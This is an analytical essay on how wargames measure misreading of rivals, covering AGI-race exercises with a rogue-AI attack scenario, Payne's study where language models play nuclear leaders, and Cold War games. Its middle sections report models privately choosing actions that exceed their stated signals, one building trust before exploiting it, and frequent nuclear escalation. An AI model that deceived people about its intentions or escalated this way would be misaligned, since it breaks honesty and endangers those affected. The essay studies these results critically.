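Some precautions made sense whoever was responsible. The players called these "no-regret" options, and they included protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Precautions like these can also reduce the harm from misreading a rival. Suppose a president has three choices, which lead to the following amounts of harm:

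| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 20 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 40 | 40 |

Let *p* be the probability that China did it. The expected harm is 100 − 80*p* from mobilising and 20 + 60*p* from cooperating. Mobilising is best only if *p* is above 75 percent, and cooperating only if it is below about 33 percent. In between, the president should strengthen defences and wait. An adviser who puts *p* at 40 percent and one who puts it at 70 percent would therefore give the same advice. Without the third option, the choice would switch at about 57 percent, so the first adviser would recommend cooperating with China and the second would recommend mobilising against it.

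Unlike Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency has a correct answer. In the scenario, China didn't launch the attack, so a player who was sure in the first turn that it had was mistaken, though perhaps reasonably. In Smith and colleagues' synopsis of that turn, Washington considers military options against "implicated state actors," so the briefing may have encouraged players to suspect a state. But players also had a reason to suspect an AI, because they had come to an exercise about AGI.

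Smith and colleagues don't report how many players blamed China in the first turn, or how confident those players were. Their account is good evidence that blaming China would change American policy a great deal, but it doesn't show how often officials would wrongly blame China.

Finding the source of an attack wouldn't show whether it was deliberate. The players wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and also ways to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, American investigators could trace them to China and wrongly conclude that the Chinese government had sent them.

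All four groups wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that both sides would be familiar with the danger. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. Doing both would be difficult, because if the United States moved forces to deter China, Beijing might conclude that the talk of a rogue AI was a cover.

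### Societal Warfare

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes another scenario, in which China actually runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI. It then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Researchers ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, but RAND's summary doesn't give their number.

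Players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and what to do. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. Suspicion of China was justified in this scenario, so the obvious error would have been to overlook its involvement. But slowness alone doesn't show that players made this error, since a group that thinks China is probably behind the campaign may still want better evidence before it retaliates.

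Players could also misread their own citizens in the scenario. The players concluded that the Chinese messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were especially convincing. If so, much of the anger had domestic causes, and officials could have correctly identified the Chinese campaign but mistaken sincere protesters for part of it.

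RAND could build on the contrast between the last two scenarios to measure false alarms and misses. Designers would write two versions of one incident, with the same opening but a few different clues, and China would have ordered the attack in only one of them. Before revealing the ending, the facilitator would ask every player how likely it was that China was responsible. If 60 percent of players blamed China when it was responsible and 50 percent did when it wasn't, *d′* would be only about 0.25, little better than guessing. The existing scenarios can't be compared this way because they differ in nearly every other respect.

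### The limits of a scripted China

Even that experiment would measure only how well players find clues that a scenario writer has planted. It would test whether they can work out who did something last week, but a president also needs to know what China will do next week if the United States mobilises or offers a deal. The script can't include that because nobody in the exercise has China's intentions.

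The problem is clearest in Two Moonshots. In the briefing, China has decided to build AGI quickly, but its purpose is left open. One player might say that China wants to dominate the world, and another that it fears American domination. These beliefs could lead to opposite recommendations, as they do in the spiral and deterrence models, but neither player could be wrong. Trying a policy wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because China doesn't exploit concessions or respond to reassurances in the exercise.

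Scripts can also make a rival seem easier to read than it is. The players in Two Moonshots hear that the Communist Party has made a decision, with a budget and a deadline. But CNAS says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. An official who rehearses only for a Chinese moonshot may later mistake ordinary spending on chips and power stations for the start of one. This is a version of Jervis's hypothesis that people see others as more centralised and coordinated than they are.

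RAND could fairly reply that a government should practise for dangerous events even if they are unlikely. CNAS itself recommends that American policymakers rehearse when and how they might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. But if players are told that China is close to AGI, they don't have to judge whether it is, which may be the hardest part of the decision. CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event or be observable from outside. In a better exercise, some groups would face a China that is racing for AGI and others a China that is spreading useful but less capable AI through its economy, with both versions of China buying the same chips.

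The Day After exercises remain useful for learning what American officials would recommend if they held a particular belief. The players argue with colleagues who represent other departments, much as real officials do, and some players have held the jobs they are playing. In Green's studies, role-play seemed to work best when people had someone to argue with, so the exercises may be better at predicting the advice a president would get than at predicting how a crisis with China would end.

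### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND has also designed two games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one of them, which explores how developing and using AGI might change those relations. RAND defines AGI here as AI that equals humans in most or all domains. The game is meant to help explain how national leaders make decisions as they bring AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. Its lessons concern how nations might behave and how to design such games.

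RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game that deals more directly with attacks on a rival's AI. The researchers ask when competitors might use cyberattacks, military force or other preventive actions to slow each other down, how beliefs about the direction and timing of AI progress affect strategy and tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They had begun playing the game by April 2026, and they describe their results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

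RAND's summaries of the two games don't give the roles, the number of turns, what players can hide, how many times the games have been played, or any results. They also don't specify whether a live team plays China or whether anyone records what the teams believe about each other. The summary of Breakwater uses the word "competitors," which may mean that people play both sides, but a facilitator could run one of them. Until those details are clear, neither game can count as evidence for or against misreading.

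Breakwater's question about timelines shows why a record of beliefs would matter. In the earlier example, the leader considering a preventive attack put the chance of domination at 48 percent. That figure falls to 24 percent if she comes to think AGI is further away and halves the chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead. It falls by the same amount if she comes to think the rival is less hostile and halves the chance that it would abuse its lead. Her decision changes in the same way in both cases, so someone who saw only her moves couldn't tell which view she had revised. The researchers would need to ask every team, before it moved, how likely the rival was to gain a decisive lead and how likely it would be to abuse one.

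A game of Breakwater could stay peaceful because the two sides trusted each other, or because each was sure the other was hostile but thought an attack on the other's data centres would fail. In the second case, peace might end as soon as either side found a better way to attack.

### Who plays Beijing

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, represented China differently in *Red Kraken*, having an AI agent play the country in a cyber campaign against American logistics. The agent tries to delay the United States when forces and supplies have to move from bases to ports. Trouble at a few terminals can spread to trucking, railways, warehouses and military contracts, so even a three-day disruption can matter. It also occupies American leaders, who have to work out whether Beijing is sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

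In the second move, the American team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent adapted, drawing on that move and on material about Chinese military doctrine and past cyber incidents linked to China. The game is about cyber strategy, not a race to build AGI, but the method could carry over to a game about one. A player who misjudges an opponent that adapts can suffer for it, and a researcher could ask the agent to write down its plan before each move.

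However, the agent's source material is a collection of cyber incidents, which records attacks but leaves out the times when Chinese officials considered an operation and decided against it. An agent that learned from such a record might rarely hold back. Players would then be right to expect it to attack, and they would have few chances to raise a false alarm.

No published game about an AGI race appears to have had Chinese officials or scholars playing China. RAND says its simulations have helped prepare international partners, but doesn't name their countries. The nearest thing to Chinese participation is in RAND's *Stabilizing US China Rivalry*, a study rather than a game, in which pairs of American and Chinese scholars outlined how the two countries might stabilize their rivalry over Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology. RAND assessed China's strategic intentions separately,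 using recent analyses of Chinese-language documents.

The pairing of Chinese and American scholars could be adapted for a game. The Chinese scholar would write down what Beijing would do at each stage of a crisis, the American would predict those answers, and then they would swap roles. The Chinese scholar couldn't speak for the Politburo and might be guarded in front of foreigners. But the American would be predicting the answers of someone who knows the debates in Beijing firsthand, and could check each prediction against what the scholar wrote.

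## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models can predict each other's moves throughout a simulated crisis, a task that would take Chinese and American scholars a lot of time, and can also write out their reasons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used this to measure, turn by turn, how well the players in a nuclear crisis read each other.

### How Payne's game records a misreading

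In *AI Arms and Influence*, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta has 347 warheads and a much bigger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn has three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation, its rival's credibility and its own judgement.
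2. In the forecast phase, it names the move it expects from its rival and says whether its confidence is high, medium or low.
3. In the decision phase, it issues a signal declaring what it intends to do, then privately chooses an action, which may be different.

The players choose their moves from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gives each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scores 0, all-out conventional war 100, and a limited nuclear strike 450. The players see only descriptions of the options, not their values.

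Both sides move at the same time, so each forecast is recorded before the rival's move is revealed. The difference between the forecast and the move gives the size and direction of the error, so researchers don't have to rely on participants' memories or infer their expectations from the outbreak of war. This is close to the procedure described earlier for Alder and Birch, with the rival's private choice in place of a written plan.

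The forecasts cover only one kind of intention, the rival's next move. Nobody scores what a player thinks its rival ultimately wants, so a model could forecast ten moves correctly while mistaking a frightened rival for an aggressor. Each forecast is also a single move instead of a set of probabilities, so there is no way to calculate a Brier score.

It's also unclear how far a model's written forecast guides its choice. Payne feeds the text of each phase into the next, so the reasons come before the decision, but he accepts that nobody can directly observe the link between them. Asking for a forecast may also change how the models play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites research on repeated games in which a model could predict its opponent's pattern without immediately acting on the prediction, and scored better when asked to predict first.

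### How well the models forecast each other

| Forecaster | Average error | Average of actual move minus forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. Jervis expected leaders to see their rivals as more hostile than they are, and only Gemini clearly fits that pattern.

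The ladder's uneven spacing makes these averages hard to interpret. All eleven conventional options fall between 3 and 100, while the last step before strategic nuclear war is worth 50 points by itself. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, so a player that forecast formal diplomatic protests (3) when its rival sent troops across the border (50) was scored as exactly right.

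The models also had different rivals to predict. GPT-5.2's game against its own copy ran for 40 turns, and neither side escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, and they must have been easy to get right. Its errors against Claude and Gemini were therefore probably larger than the table's figures.

An average error in one direction doesn't prove a biased belief either. Suppose a rival deploys tactical nuclear weapons (175) nine turns out of ten and threatens to destroy cities (850) on the tenth. A forecaster who knows these odds and has to name one move should name the deployment every time. It will be right 90 percent of the time, but the rival's moves will average about 68 points above its forecasts. GPT-5.2's average error of +43 could partly reflect this. Probability forecasts would have shown whether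 it does, and so would a count of forecasts that were far too high, but the paper gives a count only for those that were far too low.

The individual failures are more convincing. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without following through, and that desperation might now change this. Claude forecast a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might hide preparations for a real strike, but forecast only a threat. In both cases, the model wrote down the right possibility but did not forecast it.

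Both games had deadlines, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Rivals that had learned from its record to expect restraint were being reasonable, at least until the last few turns.

### Signals and trust

| Player | Action matched signal | Action exceeded signal | Action fell short of signal | Rivals rated its signals highly credible |
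|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 21% |

Rivals trusted Gemini least, and its signals were the least reliable. Much of their suspicion was therefore justified. They trusted Claude and GPT-5.2 about equally, although when Claude departed from its signal it usually did something worse than it had signaled, while GPT-5.2 more often did something milder.

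Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they rose. At low levels of the ladder, 84 percent of its actions matched its signals, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones exceeded them. Some of this pattern would appear even without a strategy, because an action that exceeds its signal is more likely to be classed as high-level. But Claude did plan some of these jumps in its private notes.

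GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude habitually went beyond its stated intent, but attributed this to "poor self-calibration," as if Claude couldn't control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 was right to distrust Claude's signals but wrong about why they were unreliable. Payne calls this error projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 assumed Claude valued consistency as much as it did.

Signals were less useful in this game than they can be in a real crisis. Under the detailed rules, a player sees its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with the rival's action, so a warning arrives at the same time as the attack. A player can learn from past signals whether its rival tends to do what it signals, but it can't use a signal to reassure the rival before both of them move.

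Threats about later turns reached the other side in time, but they usually failed. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and Claude made 34. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Some actions went further than the player had chosen. When a player picked an option at the nuclear level, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three rungs. The player learned that the escalation was an accident, but its rival saw only the result. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The software prompted players to reveal their accidents, but none told its rival that an escalation was unintended.

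According to Payne, rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. He supports his claim with quotations but doesn't report how often rivals made this mistake.

His figures imply about 105 occasions on which a player's action exceeded its signal by 50 points or more. Up to 44 percent of these were unintended if the count includes accidents, and the share is about 30 percent if it doesn't. A player that attributed every broken signal to its rival's character would have been right more often than not, but it should have given considerable weight to the possibility of an accident.

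The software made it harder to read a rival's intentions. It showed each player a record of its rival's worst breaches under the heading "significant past deceptions," and kept them there long after ordinary turns had dropped out of view. It kept no such lasting record of promises the rival had kept. Each player saw only the escalated action its rival took, so an accident would presumably appear in the list as a deception. Gemini's complaint that Claude had escalated "beyond their stated intent" uses nearly the same words as the list.

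Accidents make errors in the forecasts harder to measure. On turn 19 of one game, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action, but an accident turned it into strategic nuclear war (1,000). Gemini's forecast was 625 points below what GPT-5.2 chose and 900 below what happened. The paper doesn't specify which figure goes into the averages. It also presents this turn as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, though GPT-5.2's signal that turn was honest.

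### Why nearly every game went nuclear

Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. The 95 percent figure may be a little high, because it seems to count every action valued at 450 or more, and two of the options above that value are threats. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it only once, in a game Gemini played. The other two times, an accident escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action to that level.

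These widely reported numbers provide little evidence about misreading. Under the game's rules, whichever side escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player that correctly foresees a nuclear strike therefore has a reason to answer with a bigger one. The rules also treat a threat against cities as much weaker until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, so a first strike strengthens later threats.

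Claude was the best forecaster of the three models, but it also crossed the tactical nuclear line most often, in 86 percent of its games, compared with 79 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for GPT-5.2. If misreading drove the escalation, the worst forecasters should have escalated most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that better forecasting reduced escalation.

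The rules may also explain why no player ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training makes models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But a concession in this game also gives the rival territory and gets nothing in return.

In some scenarios, the briefing itself described the rival as hostile. In one, a player reads that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Both sides appear to receive this briefing before either has decided anything. A player that accepts the briefing has raised a false alarm, but the alarm came from the scenario's author. Claude first pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps, and it opened by returning its forces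 to their starting positions. In another game with the same briefing, Gemini launched a full strategic attack on turn 4.

Payne anticipates the objection that Cold War material in the briefings steered the models. He replies that each model played both states and kept its own style in either role, and that three models given identical briefings behaved in three different ways. So the briefings didn't determine everything, but they may still have pushed all three models in the same direction. The results can't show how far, because every game included the briefings.

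He also acknowledges that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the stakes, and that twenty-one games can suggest patterns but are too few to establish them statistically. He expected newer models to replace the ones he tested, and they have, but nobody seems to have published a replication with them.

### Objectives, training and single questions

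Concern about escalation by language models goes back at least to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In its simulations, language models ran invented countries. The models were off-the-shelf, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Most of them escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

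League and Dawson expected to find the same thing in their border crisis between Red and Blue. In the first two versions, the players chose their own aims and went no further than nuclear demonstrations. The crisis turned nuclear only in the third version, when Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms.

They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets, rather than from anything in the models. But their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu, and the researchers don't know which difference between the games mattered.

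The third version would be good for studying misreading because Red's aim is written down. If Blue had to guess Red's aim each turn, a researcher could compare its answers with Red's orders. The researcher could then run the first version to see whether Blue attributed the same aim to Red when nobody had given it to Red.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more of the blame on training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and the private meetings where officials express doubts rarely reach the training data. A model could therefore learn to expect more resolve from a rival than real leaders have. This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself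 explain League and Dawson's first two versions, where models presumably trained on much the same texts found ways out of the crisis.

Models appeared less aggressive in a large set of one-off questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

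This contradicts Payne's 95 percent less sharply than it seems to. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the rival's provocations or the models themselves. A one-off question has no rival, so the benchmark can't detect misreading.

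A single run can mislead because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Each pair of models in Payne's tournament met only six times, across different scenarios, so another tournament with the same models might well have had different winners and different blunders.

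### Models and experts in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models behave like people by giving the same game to models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised an American president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats had surrounded an American carrier group and it was unclear what the boats would do next.

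Each team faced many small boats and had to recommend when the carrier group could open fire and how it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. They gave the same materials to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, instructed each model to simulate a whole team of experts, and ran 80 simulated games for each setup.

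The models appeared to match the experts fairly well, and both groups changed their advice according to China's attitude. There was no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, a real difference could easily go undetected.

Compared with the experts, all three models were also consistently more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational model. It became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

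The simulated experts also got along far too well, in discussions that Lamparth and colleagues describe as having a "farcical harmony." The researchers found no significant change in the results even when they made the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A model that misses so large a difference is unlikely to capture the one between two real presidents, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants it to stand in for a particular leader.

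China's actions were scripted, and the experts never played against the models. The study therefore compares how people and models respond to a stated intention, but does not show whether they make the same mistakes about a hidden one.

### Models as AI companies

The study by Pham and colleagues comes closest to an AI race played by language models. They gave the models the game that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people, in which two companies choose each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

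| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but people varied much more than most of the models, which kept to a narrow range. Some people hardly ever took the unsafe option and others took it nearly every time. Replacing 340 people with 340 copies of one model would lose most of that variety, including the unusually suspicious or trusting players who may matter most in a race.

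The players also responded to different things. The opponent's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was which side was ahead, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the level of risk. A model whose choices depend little on its opponent's moves can end up racing without inferring anything about the opponent's intentions.

Some models may seem to misread a rival when they have lost track of the race itself. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They didn't run this full test on the seven models in the table, which may well do better.

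These studies recorded the models' choices without asking what they expected their rivals to do. Payne's forecast step would be easy to add, and since each choice is either safe or unsafe, the models could give their forecasts as probabilities. No published simulation seems to have done this with models playing AI laboratories or states in an AI race.

### Standing in for leaders and advising them

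Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They see wargames as a way to study how people think under pressure, whereas games between models supply data about models. Payne is more hopeful and argues that models could play thousands of crises that would be too expensive to run with people, provided researchers first work out where the models reason like people and where they don't.

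That work has barely begun, and a model's resemblance to human leaders is weak evidence that it errs for the same reasons. GPT-5.2's underestimates look like the wishful thinking that historians find in 1914, but a model trained on those historians' work might reproduce the pattern without sharing its cause. Models also lack the stress, fatigue and fear for family that could affect how a leader reads a rival.

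Experts can help judge whether a simulated adversary is realistic, but they have misperceptions of their own. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. The game tested whether an off-the-shelf system, given some preparation and a model of Russian priorities, could play a credible adversary. If NATO officers find such an opponent credible, it matches their picture of Russia. If that picture is too hostile, they would rate a system with the same bias above one that played Russia accurately.

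*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* is appropriately modest about this.

In a 2026 simulation of a dispute over Greenland, labels such as "Russia" refer only to the prompt a model received, and the findings are not claims about the countries. The researchers want people to play the same game before anyone draws conclusions about human reasoning.

Having language models play a crisis simulation is still useful for preparing games that people will play. A few hundred cheap runs can reveal that a scoring rule rewards nuclear strikes, or that a briefing leads every player to expect an attack that no one has planned. They can also produce scenarios worth testing on people, such as a previously restrained rival striking just before a deadline. Only games with human players can show how often human leaders would misread that rival.

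The evidence is more direct when a government uses a model as an adviser, because advisers are expected to forecast a rival's next move. In a crisis like Payne's, GPT-5.2 would have given an official who relied on it a forecast at least 200 points too low about one time in nine. Jensen and colleagues found that asking again might also produce a different recommendation. These results apply to particular model versions and prompts, and an official can ignore the advice.

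The Greenland study warns that a government that used one company's models throughout would rely on a single view of the world. Payne's games between copies of the same model suggest that the choice of model could matter a great deal. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, though each pair played only one game.

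*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes unclassified war games in which intelligence officers used AI assistants to help with their analysis and decisions. In a similar game, each officer could forecast a live rival's move before and after seeing the assistant's forecast. Comparing both answers with the rival's written plan would show whether the assistant corrects the officers' misreadings or passes its own misreadings on to them.

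## Crisis games of the nuclear era and their modern successors

In the 1950s, American researchers began running games in which people led imaginary nuclear powers. The players ranged from high-school students to a president's national security adviser. In many of the games, unlike in RAND's Day After exercises, people also played the rival. Some researchers asked players how tense the world seemed or why they had acted as they did. The records of such games could well contain misreadings of a rival's intentions, although most of the designers were more interested in whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon.

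### The Inter-Nation Simulation

The political scientist Harold Guetzkow developed the Inter-Nation Simulation at Northwestern University in the late 1950s. Players held offices in invented countries, divided resources between their citizens and their armed forces, and sent each other written messages. A set of formulas calculated the results of their choices. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, calls this a man-machine simulation.

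*Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) used the game to study a world with many nuclear powers. High-school students ran two rival alliances. Partway through, countries that had relied on an ally's nuclear weapons acquired their own, and the alliances then loosened. The students' messages also recorded how much hostility the countries expressed towards each other.

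That hostility was hard to score. Researchers who wanted to compare the messages with diplomatic documents from 1914 tried two methods. One counted three kinds of hostile statements, and the other used an index adapted from psychology. The two scores should have been positively correlated, but the correlations were small and negative, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Given this disagreement, neither score is a safe guide to what the senders intended, and a player can also write angry letters to a neighbour without planning to attack it.

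Hermann and Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, tried to check the simulation against a real crisis. They disguised the countries of 1914 and chose players whose personalities resembled those of the leaders. They cautioned that this pilot project mainly examined a way of evaluating simulations. Even a run that ended in war wouldn't have shown whether the leaders of 1914 misread each other, because players can go to war for other reasons, such as honouring their alliances.

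A later study, *Counterattack or Delay* (Hermann, Hermann and Cantor, 1974), came closer to testing whether players attribute hostile intent to the wrong country. It reanalysed a series of runs in which a nation received warning of an imminent strategic attack but didn't know who was behind it. The nation's leaders could counterattack or wait. Seven factors seemed to affect their choice: whether the nation had a system for protecting its weapons, its economic strength, its military strength, how tense the leaders thought the world was, how ambiguous they found the situation, their decision-making style, and their self-esteem.

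Hermann and colleagues concluded that invulnerable weapons are not enough to ensure stability in an extreme crisis. Such weapons allow a leader to wait for better information without losing the ability to retaliate, but leaders with the same weapons may still respond differently if one of them sees a more threatening world.

Unlike most later games, this experiment recorded perceptions. However, perceived tension is a belief about the world in general, and the seven factors don't include which country the leaders suspected or whether they were right. Even reasonable suspicions would often be wrong. If there are three possible attackers, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a leader who judges the evidence correctly and strikes the most likely one will still hit an innocent country half the time.

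Bremer took the human players out of the Inter-Nation Simulation and had a computer program make their decisions. A researcher can look up exactly how such a program will react to a rival. But its rules are the programmer's theory of how leaders think, so any misreading it produces was already part of that theory.

### RAND, MIT and the Pentagon

Officials and defence analysts played looser games. Teams typically acted as they thought the real leaders would, an umpire ruled out impossible moves, and nobody had perfect intelligence about the enemy. Players could therefore misread their opponents in almost any of these games, and the opponents could have explained afterwards what they had meant.

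*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the games that RAND staff played in person in the 1950s, shortly before the organisation turned to computer-based ones. According to the paper, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in play, while the social scientists were more restrained. Many of the staff had fled the Second World War or lived through it, and their thinking about nuclear weapons depended partly on whether they saw nuclear war as possible, probable or almost inevitable.

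The launches alone don't show whether the mathematicians thought worse of the Soviet Union than the social scientists did. A player who believes war is inevitable has a reason to strike first, even against a rival he considers peaceful for now. The two groups may also have disagreed about what a nuclear strike would achieve, or differed in their willingness to order one.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the designers of an exercise called DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe to use as possible. The American team still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack, according to the game's record, which Ludvik (2019) quotes in *Article Review 120*. This was a prediction about how the enemy would respond, and the game couldn't test it because the team never bombed anyone.

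Some senior officials found such games lifelike. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, developed several at the request of Walt Rostow, the deputy national security adviser. A few months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are." His opinion carries some weight because he had experience of both, but a game can reproduce the pressure and confusion of a crisis without reproducing how well Washington understands Moscow, especially when Americans are playing the Soviets.

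The same problem affects the SIGMA games, in which the Pentagon rehearsed American intervention in Vietnam during the 1960s. Later writers often describe them as a warning that Washington ignored, because bombing failed to break North Vietnam's will in the games. The Americans who played Hanoi do seem to have judged its resolve well. But the contemporary record contains little about what players thought of nuclear weapons. In SIGMA I, held in 1964, the only reason players gave for not using them was that they weren't militarily useful. This doesn't show how well the team playing Washington anticipated the team playing Hanoi.

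Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game held in 1983, is probably the most famous of the official games, and accounts of it are among the hardest to check. In the usual version, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. The American team tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping that the Soviets would see the restraint and stop. The Soviet team saw the strikes as an attack on its homeland and answered with a huge salvo, killing about half a billion people in the simulation. Much of this comes from a participant's book published almost thirty years later. The Pentagon has released an official report, but with large parts blacked out.

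If the story is accurate, one live team in Proud Prophet misread another's signal, with terrible results. But the Soviet players might have understood that the Americans wanted to limit the war and retaliated anyway, because they weren't willing to accept a nuclear strike in return for peace. To tell which happened, historians would need a record of what the Soviet team discussed before the salvo.

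### Why senior players held back

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. The players included senior civilian and military leaders, among them McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Only some of the games had nuclear-armed opponents. The records include long post-game discussions in which players explained and debated their decisions. The players were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and Pauly searched their explanations for five kinds of reason.

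| Reason for restraint | What players said, roughly | Games where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy would retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons weren't needed or wouldn't help | 9 |
| Reputation | Others would think badly of the United States | 8 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | It would make later use more likely | 1 |

A game could contain several of these. In five games, deterrence was the only reason.

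Ludvik admires Pauly's study but questions roughly a quarter of its coding. In a game called EPSILON 72, participants said none of them had seen "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited fighting, and they doubted a nuclear conflict would stay limited. Pauly coded this as deterrence alone, although the first part sounds more like practicality. The study also describes its scenarios very briefly, even in the appendix. One is called only a crisis in Poland. Restraint would be remarkable if Soviet and NATO armies were fighting each other, but hardly surprising if the crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out.

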